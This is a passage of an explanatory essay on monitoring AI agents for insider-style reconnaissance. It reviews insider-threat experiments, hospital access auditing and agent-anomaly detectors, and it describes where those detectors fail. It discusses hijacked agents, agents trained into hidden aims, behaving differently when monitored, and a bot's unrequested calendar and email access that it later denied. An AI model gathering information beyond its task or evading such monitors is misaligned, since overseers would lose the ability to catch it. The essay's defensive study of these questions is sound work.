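Few companies will release a year of their employees' activity, so most later research has relied on synthetic data. The best-known datasets come from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. They contain simulated employees' logins, file accesses and emails, with planted insider attacks and an answer file that identifies the attackers. Kausar and colleagues used a part of release 4.2 that covers 252 users over 501 days. They summarized each user's day as a row of measures, including after-hours activity, file copying, and deviation from others in the same role.

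CERT is useful for comparing methods because its malicious activity is labelled and anyone can download the data. A high score shows that a detector can find planted scenarios among simulated normal behaviour, but not how many innocent employees it would flag in a real organisation. Fixed rules generated the normal behaviour too, so it includes disruptions such as parental leave, project changes and covering for sick colleagues only if the designers thought to add them.

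In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise the CERT dataset for repetitive behaviour and logs with little meaningful content. They built an alternative, ChimeraLog, in which AI agents play the 20 employees of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution. The simulated employees hold meetings, write emails and plan their own days, and the malicious ones keep up their regular duties. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of .99 on CERT and .83 on ChimeraLog. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are.) The detectors also became less accurate on data that differed from their training data.

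Yu and colleagues have an interest in showing that their own dataset, ChimeraLog, is harder than CERT, and it is also synthetic. About a fifth of its log entries belong to attacks, far more than any office would see. Still, the drop suggests that near-perfect scores on CERT are due in large part to how regular its data is.

### What changes when the user is an agent

In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, written for Splunk, which sells security software, Sharad argues that behavioural analytics already does most of what is needed for agents and that the remaining problem is collecting the right records. Sharad also concedes that judging an agent by human standards could produce many false positives, and that treating it as ordinary automation could mean missing the anomaly. Every step of behavioural analytics needs some adjustment for agents.

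The number of files read is a poor measure, because one command can read thousands. ELICIT had a mild form of this problem when people searched an entire shared drive or software updated files in the background. Its designers merged each burst of more than 20 file or folder events, at over two per second, into a single event. An agent may work at that speed for an entire session, and the same rule would then hide most of what it did. It makes more sense to count tool calls separately from the files they return, and to count how many different folders or document owners those files came from.

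ELICIT also had detectors for activity outside normal working hours. For an agent, a read at three in the morning means little, because agents run on schedules and serve people in several time zones. The trigger for a session is more informative, and a session that no person, schedule or known service started deserves attention regardless of the time.

An agent's own past is harder to use as a baseline than an employee's because the agent's tasks vary so much. Suppose 90% of an assistant's sessions are for writing letters, in which it opens five documents on average, and 10% are for summarizing archives, in which it opens 400. The overall average is 44.5 documents, so a letter session that opened 40 would look slightly below average, although that is eight times the average for a letter. Separate baselines for each type of task fix this, but they require the software to sort free-text requests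 into types, and a new type of request has no baseline.

Most baselines also take roughly 14 days of activity to establish, and some rules need 28, according to *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the security vendor Exabeam. Rules that depend on a baseline therefore do not fire for agents that exist for only hours or days. Exabeam acknowledges this gap, along with the difficulty of linking one agent's activity when it uses several credentials. A partial remedy is to build a baseline for each type of agent, so that a new copy can be compared with the history of earlier ones.

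Agents can be compared with much larger peer groups than human employees can, which makes rare behavior easier to assess. If a purchasing clerk has eleven colleagues with the same job, the software can hardly estimate how often an innocent clerk does something that happens one day in a thousand. Among 4,000 agent sessions on the same task, something that happens in one session in a thousand would appear about four times. One session in 4,000 opening the security team's rota is therefore a much stronger sign of reconnaissance than one clerk in twelve opening it. The comparison works best when the sessions share a model version, tools, permissions and type of task.

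A baseline also includes whatever was happening when the software learned it. ELICIT's designers assumed that their existing traffic was normal when they set the detectors' false-alarm rates. If an agent has looked up approval limits unnecessarily since its first day, the software will classify those lookups as normal for that agent.

Exabeam lists several alerts for agents, including alerts for the first use of a tool and for unusual numbers of requests or tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It says that individual signals may be weak but that combining them produces meaningful results. Neither Exabeam nor Sharad gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so although their claims may be right, a buyer cannot tell from either document how many innocent sessions an analyst would have to review.

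### Detectors designed for agents

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls from a gateway's records, without access to the agent's reasoning. One of the paper's two test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments fit, and fetches each department's checklist. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, it might fetch the orthopaedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one, and both orders are normal.

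TraceAegis gives each tool a level according to where it appears in past runs. Tools whose order can vary share a level. The system then splits every run into short units, such as one leading to orthopaedics and one to psychiatry, and a language model summarises the conditions for each, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. When a new session arrives, the system checks whether each unit has occurred before, and then whether its conditions hold. Without the splitting, the F1 score of the version using DeepSeek-V3 fell from .965 to .756.

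The other test agent handles purchase requests. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper user requests or malicious tool responses. In one kind of improper request, the user asked the agent to search for sensitive files. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96% of the abnormal hospital runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The published scores imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 7%, respectively. They also imply a rate of about 36% on hospital runs with the smaller model Gemma-3-27B, so the detector's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses.

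Liu and colleagues also tested the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five regular stages. The system caught 132 of 140 sequences that a red team had disturbed, but they report no false-positive rate for this test.

All three agents follow workflows, which TraceAegis learns well. An office assistant that accepts any request follows a much less fixed order of steps, so it has fewer patterns to break. It opens the cleaning contract and the security rota with the same file reader, so the tool sequence is identical and only the argument differs.

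Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the text of tool arguments and responses helps in detecting attacks. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions. In the attacked sessions, an adversary had altered a tool's input, its output, or both. A detector that used only tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response had an area under the curve of .64. Detectors that could use the text of the arguments and responses had areas from .89 to .975. Another drawback of leaving the arguments out of the log, as Ben Naim recommends, is therefore that detectors can't use their text.

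The best detector in that comparison caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of benign ones. A neural network in the same study did much worse on the 57 sessions where the attacker had changed only a tool's input, for example by substituting one file path for another, and caught 37% of them. That is a small sample, but of all the attacks in RAS-Eval, these attacks look the most like an agent opening a file it does not need.

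Zavrak also found that careless testing can make a detector look better than it is. When the same tasks appeared in training and test data, the area under the curve for the detector without text rose from .64 to .898, because it had memorised which tools went with which tasks. Zavrak could not fully rule out a similar problem with RAS-Eval, where all the attacks targeted one model but the benign sessions came from eight, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's style.

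### When the baseline moves

A detector that is accurate when trained can become unreliable after the organisation connects new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested this on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in areas such as email, banking and coding. When every tool was familiar, the paper's sequence model, which reads tool calls in order, had an area under the curve of .936, caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.5% of innocent sessions. With all the tool names hidden, the area fell to .674 and the model wrongly flagged 73.7% of innocent sessions.

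A cruder detector that ignored tool names and used measures such as session length had an area of .830 in both conditions. It did worse than the sequence model on familiar tools but better on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that relied on tool names lost their advantage when roughly half of the tools were new. Abbasi and colleagues prevented most of this decline by hiding some names at random during training. The sequence model trained this way had an area of .794 with no names at all, and its false-positive rate stayed at 7% or below.

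Recalibrating the threshold was less successful. The researchers took 200 sessions from an area of work that was new to the detectors and reset each detector's threshold to restore its usual alert rate. This reduced one detector's false alarms, but that detector still flagged over 20% of innocent sessions. In a calculation that assumed attacks in 2% of sessions, the sequence model's detection rate fell below 28%.

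Detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which is a collection of recorded agent runs. All of them did about as well as chance, with areas under the curve between .47 and .52. One detector that read the full text had scored .999 on AgentDrift by picking up quirks of how the data was made. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. The high scores on CERT may also reflect quirks of how that data was made.

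Model updates will be the most common kind of drift for agents' owners, and these tests do not isolate them. Defenders can prepare by keeping a separate baseline for each model version and running a fixed set of old requests on the new version before deploying it. If the new version opens twice as many files for the same letters, the old threshold will no longer work. But somebody should check the extra files before accepting the new baseline, in case the new version has started gathering information it does not need for the letters.

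Abbasi and colleagues also tried AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that does not learn a baseline. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck transferred well, with an area of about .93 on AgentDojo. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes detectors that look for explicit signals in a run from those that interpret the run in light of its task.

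| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 (Liu and colleagues) | Hospital agent | 96% | 3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing agent | 93% | 7% |
| Decision trees using text (Zavrak) | RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% |
| Decision trees using text | ATBench, 999 short sessions with many tools | 64% | 27% |
| Sequence model (Abbasi and colleagues) | AgentDrift, familiar tools | 68% | 4.5% |
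| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the attacks and the innocent sessions differ. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The false alarm rate also depends on which innocent sessions are tested. One of their own detectors wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are innocent sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Much of an office assistant's legitimate but unusual work could be hard negatives.

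### Hijacked agents and agents with aims of their own

None of these tests involves an agent that gathers knowledge on its own initiative. In AgentDrift and AgentDojo, an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Zavrak's attacks tamper with tools' inputs and outputs, and the abnormal runs for TraceAegis begin with an improper request or a bad tool response. ChimeraLog comes closer because its malicious employees are AI agents with regular work to do, but the researchers specified the attacks they carry out.

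*TrajAD* (2026) focuses on procedural errors, such as endless loops, invented tool arguments and redundant steps. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks actions that do not fit known legitimate runs. It traces whether each argument came from the user's prompt or from something the agent retrieved, and whether that source was trusted. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions, but because it checks actions, it may miss an agent doing reconnaissance, which can spend a long time only retrieving information.

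Detection rates measured on hijacked agents probably overstate how often detectors would catch an agent with its own aims. A hijacked agent starts behaving differently partway through a session, and other sessions on the same task usually don't show that change, so a detector can look for the difference. If an agent acquired its aim in training, every copy has that aim from its first session, and there may be no such difference to detect.

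Grok Bot's background check-ins are a harmless example. If other customers' bots made them too, the unrequested attempts to open calendars and email would have looked normal in a comparison between copies.

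## What experiments with human insiders say about which signs to look for

An honest search and a fraudulent one may look equally unusual, or equally normal, when compared with a baseline. To tell them apart, defenders need signs that depend on the purpose of a search. The most direct evidence about such signs comes from experiments in which employees researched the same subject, some for an innocent reason and some for a hostile one.

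### One subject, two purposes

ELICIT's red team had simulated spying on a corporate network, but nobody had run the same searches for innocent reasons. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) describes how the work on ELICIT led engineers and social scientists at MITRE to compare malicious insiders with a benign group.

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 61 MITRE employees to a malicious or a benign role. In both roles, they played an employee who was short of money. The malicious employee had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere, on condition that they brought inside information about a sensitive contract. The benign employee was researching a topic for a high-profile team and could earn a promotion by doing it well. Participants had 10 hours over seven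 days to search the company intranet and the internet on a monitored laptop, and then handed in their findings on a CD.

The researchers could tell one group to act maliciously, but telling the other group not to would have revealed the study's purpose. They therefore told everyone that the study was a test of software against keystroke logging, the secret recording of what someone types. This let participants consent to monitoring without knowing the real reason for it. The person running the sessions did not know the hypotheses either, which made the study double-blind. The researchers excluded a few people who had guessed the hypotheses or had not completed the task properly.

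Malicious participants ran more searches than benign ones, downloaded as many documents on the subject as they could find, and handed most of them over whole. Benign participants gathered less and spent time organising what they found. The average CD from the malicious group held 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the benign group. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and more often reached information indirectly, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to avoid the monitoring. The benign group showed no significant signs of evasion.

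An agent preparing a fraud would need to know who does what, so it would be useful to know whether malicious participants looked up colleagues and projects more often. Caputo and colleagues mention project sites and people's shared folders, but do not make clear whether the malicious group used these more or avoided them. They also report the differences they found but not every measure they tried, so a reader cannot tell which expected signs failed to distinguish the groups.

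A difference between two averages may also be of little use for catching individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that benign participants run 20 searches on average and malicious ones 30, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. With 30 people in each group, that difference would be statistically significant. But if the counts follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 45 searches would wrongly flag about 5% of the benign group and catch only 16% of the malicious one. Caputo and colleagues give the average number of megabytes but not the spread, so readers can't calculate how well a threshold on that measure would have worked.

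### The experiments of 2018 and 2021

MITRE later repeated the idea with more people on live corporate networks. In 2018, 150 employees in the office searched for sensitive information and collected it. In 2021, another 150, all working remotely because of the pandemic, also had to send it out of the network. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes the three groups in the 2021 experiment:

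- Benign participants sent the information out as part of their everyday work for a government customer.
- Malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario but sent it to a competitor.
- "Super malicious" participants had the malicious scenario and were also experts in cyber attack and defence.

Fifty of the employees had such expertise, according to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators*. Sensors recorded their computer activity, including file, email, clipboard, printing and web use, during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. Participants also explained their decisions in interviews and questionnaires. The researchers collected more than 10 terabytes of data.

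In 2023 they combined the two experiments into one dataset with 8,626 different computer activities. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that malicious employees again used different search and collection strategies from benign employees doing the same task. Most of the indicators worked for both office and remote staff, but most also needed data from the employee's own computer, which network sensors could not supply. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to that data is probably a record made by its own software or by a gateway.

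The order of activities mattered much less than the researchers had thought it might. They built 5,957,005 sequences from activities they had already identified as risk indicators, and only 13 looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants. Some of the 13 may be due to chance, because a test with a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive would produce about six false positives across that many sequences. MITRE advises organisations to look for combinations of specific high-risk activities, in any order. It adds that nobody has yet established how close together in time those activities should be.

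The 2021 participants used 24 techniques to get data out and 76 to avoid discovery or blame. Many of these techniques broke no rule. Many of the techniques for removing data were visible in the logs, but malicious uses were hard to tell from legitimate ones. MITRE therefore recommends focusing on risky activity before any data leaves, which supports monitoring reads. One of its categories of evasion is "learning and reconnaissance", so at least some people with a hostile purpose gathered information to protect themselves as well as to complete the task.

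The indicators are mostly secret. MITRE's *Media & Publications* explains that the insider-threat team does not publish most of its technical products, partly to avoid helping adversaries. Leaders of insider-risk programmes can request these indicators free of charge, and MITRE (2026) still lists its models of malicious search and collection among its products in highest demand. This secrecy is sensible for a defender, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results. If the researchers had tested all 8,626 activities at the usual 5% significance level, about 430 would have appeared to separate the groups by chance alone, and MITRE's public summaries do not explain how they corrected for this. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes the indicators from one 150-person experiment as ready for evaluation in working programmes, which does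 not mean they have already caught insiders there.

### Was anomaly detection unhelpful?

MITRE's summary of the 2021 experiment lists anomaly detection among the approaches that were "not helpful for detecting insider risk". It gives no method or figures to support this conclusion. Taken literally, the conclusion contradicts ELICIT's results, which came largely from looking for unusual behaviour.

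The studies' different comparison groups may explain this. According to Maloof and Stephens, the insiders in three of ELICIT's five scenarios gathered information unrelated to their duties. Detectors fired because these insiders searched and browsed unusually often and made queries that were unusual for them. The innocent people in that comparison were colleagues doing their normal jobs, whereas those in MITRE's experiment had the same special task as the malicious participants.

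A detector that compared each of the 150 participants in 2021 with their own previous week might flag everyone, because they had all just started collecting material on a new subject and sending it out. Its detection rate would then be 100%, but so would its false-positive rate among the benign participants. If the same malicious employees worked among 1,500 colleagues in an ordinary week, the detector could look excellent. In both cases it would be detecting the unusual task, which would be a good clue to the purpose only in the second.

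Anomaly detection could also have failed in the opposite way, if the super malicious participants used their expertise to make their activity look normal. Without MITRE's figures, we can't tell which happened, or whether both did.

The studies also measured success differently. In ELICIT, a detection was a day when the insider scored above 0.5. MITRE's researchers looked for activities that differed between groups, and their public summaries give no detection rate for individuals. ELICIT's figures are therefore more useful for estimating how many alerts analysts would receive, while MITRE's design is better for testing whether anything in those alerts reveals the purpose of the access.

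Besides detecting anomalies, ELICIT combined alerts for specific risky activities, an approach close to what MITRE now recommends. MITRE's conclusion is easier to defend as a warning against treating unusual behaviour as evidence of bad intent than as a reason to abandon baselines.

In the same summary, MITRE dismisses frameworks designed for outside attackers. It argues elsewhere that malicious insiders behave differently from outsiders because they know how to use the organisation's processes. As with the kill chain, this objection is weaker for a newly deployed agent.

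### Someone else at the keyboard

Research on masqueraders, people who use someone else's account, has produced much higher detection rates. In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo assume that people know their own files and search them narrowly, while an intruder has to look around.

The researchers tested this with 60 computer science students, who each had 15 minutes at an absent coworker's computer. The computer held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information useful for identity theft or financial gain. The students were randomly assigned to three scenarios. In the malicious scenario, the student had money problems, resented the coworker's promotion, and was looking for information to profit from. In the benign scenario, the student's own hard drive had failed and they needed to finish an urgent team project.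 In the neutral scenario, the student had no particular reason to use the computer.

Malicious students opened many more files than the others and spent a larger share of their actions browsing through folders. They used search tools about as much as the other groups did, so a defender who counted only search queries would have missed the difference. The researchers attribute the similar search use to the penalty that malicious students faced if caught, which led most of them to avoid the search tools.

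Ben Salem and Stolfo then built a detector from the normal activity of 18 other students, recorded on their own computers for about four days each. For every two-minute period, it measured the number of files opened, the number of actions with search tools, and the share of actions spent browsing folders. The detector learned each student's normal range from the first 80% of that student's data, without any examples of attacks.

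| Measures used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three search measures | 100% | 1.1% |
| How often each application ran | 90.2% | 42.1% |

These rates are per two-minute period. Eight hours of continuous activity contain 240 such periods, so a false-positive rate of 1.1% would mean two or three false alarms per person per day. For some students with little recorded activity, the rate was between 11% and 15%.

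The perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the malicious periods involved not only a hostile purpose but also a different person, a different computer and a 15-minute limit. None of the 18 students would lend a computer for the attacks, so the intruders never used the machines on which the detector had learned normal behaviour. A detection rate for the benign intruders would have helped to separate the effect of being a stranger from the effect of wanting to steal, but Ben Salem and Stolfo do not report one.

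An older dataset allows a partial comparison. It contains the commands of 70 Unix users, and its "intrusions" are stretches of one user's ordinary work inserted into another's record, so the user changes but nobody has a hostile purpose. When Ben Salem and Stolfo applied the same kind of detector to groups of similar commands in this data, it caught 95% of the inserted stretches but wrongly flagged 61% of normal ones. The data have no timestamps and possibly little searching, so the lack of a hostile purpose may not explain the weaker result. The result does show that a change of user can be hard to detect when the new user is doing ordinary work.

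Masquerade detection is relevant to agents when somebody steals an agent's credential and uses it to explore. MITRE's experiments are the closer comparison for an agent that pursues an aim of its own, because it is the same user with a different purpose. The masquerade detector is also based on the assumption that legitimate users know the file system. A new agent does not, so it may search as broadly as an intruder while doing exactly what its manager asked.

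The researchers also planted decoys, files that no legitimate task needs. In a talk on the study's design, Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) report that decoys exposed every masquerader within ten minutes, and more than 40% of them in the first minute. Decoys require no baseline of normal behaviour, which helps with agents that exist for only an hour. But an agent that summarises a whole folder will open any decoy in it.

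### Which signs could carry over to an agent

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Sign | Evidence from people | Possible value for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more than the task needs | Malicious participants handed in over five times as much data (Caputo and colleagues) | Good, if defenders know what the task needed |
| Breadth of search | Malicious intruders opened far more files (Ben Salem and Stolfo) | Moderate for experienced agents, poor for new ones |
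| Order of actions | 13 of nearly six million sequences looked useful (MITRE) | Poor for general assistants, better in fixed workflows |
| Repeated return to a subject | Not measured separately | Good if the sessions have unrelated tasks |
| More, shorter sessions | More common in the malicious group (Caputo and colleagues) | Poor, because software often decides when a session starts |
| Unusual working hours | MITRE advises against using them unless the case is egregious | Very poor |

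Collecting more than the task requires looks like the most promising sign, because the reason for it could apply to an agent as well as a person. Someone who gathers information for an undisclosed purpose needs material that the stated task does not. But the effect may differ in size for agents. Sorting documents takes an employee hours, so a thief has reason to skip it and take everything. An agent can summarise 300 documents in minutes, and the summary may be all it needs. Its output could then be small even when its reading was excessive, so defenders should compare the task with both what the agent read and what it handed over.

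An agent that searches widely may be looking for something outside its task, or it may not yet know where things are. An honest agent with a memory should search more narrowly as it learns its way around, at least if its tasks stay similar. If it is on its fiftieth renewal letter and still opening folders from departments it hasn't searched before, inexperience is no longer a good explanation. This test would not work for an agent without a memory, which starts from nothing each time.

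The weak result for order may partly reflect how varied people are. A general office assistant is more like an employee in this respect than the workflow agents that TraceAegis monitored are, so MITRE's advice to look for combinations in any order seems the better starting point. An agent's session is also a natural period over which to combine signs, but this doesn't fully solve the timing problem because an agent can keep notes and continue in a later session.

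Returning repeatedly to a subject is the most speculative sign. Some of ELICIT's simulated insiders came back to the same topic on several days, but nobody tested whether innocent employees did so just as often. For an AI agent, the sign would be strongest if the agent kept looking up the subject during unrelated tasks, such as reading about payment approvals in a session about parking permits and again in one about training courses.

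Signs of evasion are the hardest to apply to AI agents. Malicious participants in the human studies had a reason to hide, and Ben Salem and Stolfo's students knew they faced a penalty if caught. An agent has no job to lose, and although it may still behave differently when it detects monitoring, there is no reason to expect it to act like a nervous employee, for example by clearing a browser's history.

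Agents would be good subjects for an experiment like MITRE's. Ben Salem and Stolfo recruited only computer science students because differences between people were the largest source of uncontrolled variation. Copies of one model differ much less than people do. Researchers could also run hundreds of sessions with the same model, giving it an innocent purpose in some and a hostile purpose in others, and they wouldn't need a cover story for the control group. But an agent told to play a spy may search like the spies in its training data, just as MITRE's employees may have searched the way they imagined thieves would.

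## Judging whether each read belongs to the task

In the experiments with employees, the most promising sign of a hostile purpose was collecting more than the task required. To use that sign, defenders need some idea of what the task required. A baseline does not give them this, because it describes only what other sessions read.

Suppose the cleaning contract mentions a side letter from 2014 that limits price rises. The agent opens the side letter in the legal department's archive, something only one of 4,000 comparable sessions has done. This read is very unusual, but the renewal letter would be wrong without it. Now suppose 3,900 of those sessions needed a single name and opened the complete staff directory, with everyone's job title and manager. That read is normal, even though the task required almost none of the information it returned.

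A need-to-know test compares each read with the assignment, so it should flag the directory and pass the side letter, while a peer-group comparison would do the reverse. Hospitals have used need-to-know tests on their own staff for more than a decade.

### How hospitals audit access to patient records

A hospital usually lets many more people open a patient's record than need to. Permissions are hard to keep up to date when residents and medical students may change departments every week, and refusing a legitimate request could harm a patient. So hospitals tend to allow access, log it, and look for misuse afterwards.

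One approach is to flag access when the reader has a suspicious relationship to the person whose record was opened. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that links personnel data with activity in the record system to find employees who opened the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or VIPs. Such access can be legitimate, since a nurse may have to treat her neighbour. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week and found that five simple reasons could explain between 16% and 43% of the accesses that such rules flag as high-risk.

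In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) looked for a good reason for every access. Their "explanation template" is a database query that searches for a path from a patient to the employee who opened the patient's record. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects the two and explains why he opened her record. A longer path might connect Bob to Dr Mike through an appointment, and Dr Mike to Dr Dave through the paediatrics department, where both work. Alice's appointment with another doctor would not alone explain Dr Dave's access, because that path doesn't reach him.

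They tested the idea on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

| Reasons the system could use | Accesses examined | Share explained |
|---|---|---:|
| Appointment, visit or document, or an earlier access by the same user | All | 90% |
| Appointment, visit or document | First accesses only | 11% |
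| All of the above, plus groups of colleagues | All, on the seventh day | Over 94% |
| Direct links, with laboratory, medication and radiology records added | First accesses, seventh day | 34% |
| Links that combine two kinds of record | First accesses, seventh day | 51% |
| Links through groups of colleagues | First accesses, seventh day | 73% |

The drop from 90% to 11% shows how much of the higher figure comes from repeat accesses. An earlier access explains why someone came back to a record, but not why they first opened it. If the first access was snooping, this rule counts all the later ones as explained.

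Many of the missing reasons involved nurses, because the hospital books appointments with doctors and not with the nurses who work alongside them. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the first six days of logs to group people who often opened the same records, and assumed that a doctor's appointment could also explain a close colleague's access. Group size matters a great deal. Putting all 12,000 users into one group would explain 81% of first accesses on the seventh day, but only because any user's appointment with a patient would then explain every other user's access to that patient's record.

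To estimate errors, the researchers paired users and patients at random, creating as many fake accesses as there were real ones. When the system used appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses it explained were real. This fell to 66% after the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records. If the 66% and the 73% in the last row come from the same test, and that test had equal numbers of real and fake accesses, the system also explained roughly 38% of the fake ones.

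Random pairs are also easier to reject than real snooping. Only about 3 in 10,000 possible pairs of user and patient occurred in the log, so a random pair seldom resembles a real one. A nurse who looks up a colleague being treated in her own clinic probably belongs to the same group as the colleague's doctor, so the system would count her access as explained. The test included no confirmed misuse, so it doesn't measure how often the system detects snooping.

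Even with 94% of accesses explained, as many as 270,000 a week could remain unexplained. Some of the departments with the most unexplained accesses, such as anaesthesiology and a nursing team that helps with intravenous lines, work all over the hospital. The same problem arose in ELICIT with administrative staff. In a follow-up, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012), Fabbri and LeFevre also used patients' diagnoses to explain accesses. For instance, a cancer diagnosis could help explain why an oncologist opened a record.

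### Reasons and patterns of collaboration

Chen, Nyemba and Malin (2012), in *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems*, relied on the fact that hospital staff work in teams. Their system groups employees who open the same patients' records into communities and flags anyone whose access differs enough from that of every community. A second version also considers what the patients have in common, such as their diagnoses. On three months of logs from a large medical centre, both versions did better than existing methods. The second version did better than the first when there were few illicit users, but as their number grew, similarities among the patients whose records they opened made them harder to distinguish from ordinary staff.

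Working relationships between individual hospital staff change quickly, so such patterns could go out of date. In *Auditing Medical Records Accesses via Healthcare Interaction Networks* (2012), the same three researchers found that relationships between departments were stable, and suggested auditing at that level.

A test based on collaboration is a more sophisticated way to identify unusual behaviour, and it can substitute for a reason when nobody has recorded one. But it judges the user as a whole. Fabbri and LeFevre argue that judging individual accesses works better when staff are generally well behaved and misuse is isolated, as when hospital employees opened Britney Spears's record in 2008. Their method also gives an auditor a specific claim to check, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave".

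Fabbri later founded a company that sells auditing software, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He told Healthcare IT News, in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, that the industry should look beyond the number of accesses to their context. He also pointed out that a doctor may see a patient and write the note 24 hours later. An auditor who checks before then will find no reason for a proper access.

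The search for good reasons should carry over to agents better than the list of suspicious relationships, since an agent has no neighbours or relatives to look up. But hospitals have an advantage because their appointments and orders are already in database tables, while an office agent's reasons are scattered through requests, emails and documents. Hospital auditing is also less settled than its long history suggests. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), early research on it suffered from limited context in the logs and a lack of validated metrics.

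An unexplained access may still be proper. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a trial at an academic medical centre, staff received an email saying they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose". The word "known" matters because the reason may lie in information the auditing software cannot access.

### Tracing a read back to the request

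Defenders could build the same kind of path for an agent, from the request through earlier results to the item it opened. The manager's request names the cleaning contract. Suppose the contract requires renewals to follow the purchasing policy, and the policy names the director of operations as the approver. The agent then looks up the director in the staff directory. Software can check each step by searching the request and earlier results for the name of the next item. These steps are even easier to check in program code, because files name the files they depend on.

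Some links are too weak to explain why the agent read a file. If the agent lists a folder of 600 files, all 600 names appear in an earlier result, so a rule that accepts any earlier mention would explain a read of any of them. A stricter rule would accept a link only if the request calls for the file or an earlier document cites or depends on it. This rule would leave more reads unexplained, but its explanations would be better evidence that a read belongs to the task.

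As with the doctor's late note, the evidence that explains an agent's read may appear only afterward. An agent might open a settings file on a hunch and discover twenty calls later that the fault was in it. Tracing can explain this read at the end of the session but not at the moment it happens. Waiting until the end also delays any warning.

Another option is to make the agent give a reason for every read. Fabbri and LeFevre rejected this for doctors because of the burden, but an agent can write a reason in a second. But the reason comes from the system under suspicion, and Grok Bot's denial of its own requests shows that a model can be wrong about its actions without meaning to deceive. A reason is most useful when it refers to something a reviewer can check, such as a clause in the contract.

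Agent-Sentry already traces where the arguments of an agent's actions came from. Using a similar trace to decide whether each read was necessary is still a proposal. No one has published the share of reads it can explain, so there is no figure to compare with the hospital's 94%.

### Asking a second model

When no document links a read to the request, a person or a second model has to judge whether the read made sense. A model can judge many more reads than people can. It receives the request, the read and some of the session before the read, and estimates how likely it is that the read served the task.

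AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi and colleagues tested, is the closest existing example. But in those tests, planted instructions had given the agents a different goal, which often leads to an action plainly unrelated to the request. A single read of an approvals page during a billing task is harder to judge, so AlignmentCheck's detection rate of about 90% would probably be lower for reconnaissance. An organisation could check this on its own records by asking experienced staff to label a few hundred reads as needed, reasonable or unexplained, and comparing the model's answers with theirs.

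Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial version that customers must apply to try. Lightweight statistical models first pick out unusual sessions. A further stage reasons about those sessions and writes an explanation of its verdict, and the last examines individual tool calls. The system works on stored logs, so it does not slow the agent down. Google gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

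This order saves money, but sessions reach the test for unnecessary reads only if they first look unusual. An agent that downloads the full staff directory in nearly every session might never look unusual enough to reach that test. A defender could correct for this by also sending a small random sample of ordinary sessions to the later stages.

Google Cloud also requires customers to record the text of prompts and responses, text that Ben Naim would remove for privacy. A second model can hardly judge relevance without knowing the task, but it may not need the agent's written reasoning. One reason to leave that reasoning out at first is that a fluent justification could persuade the second model that a read was necessary when nothing in the request or the documents suggests it was.

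### Repeating the task

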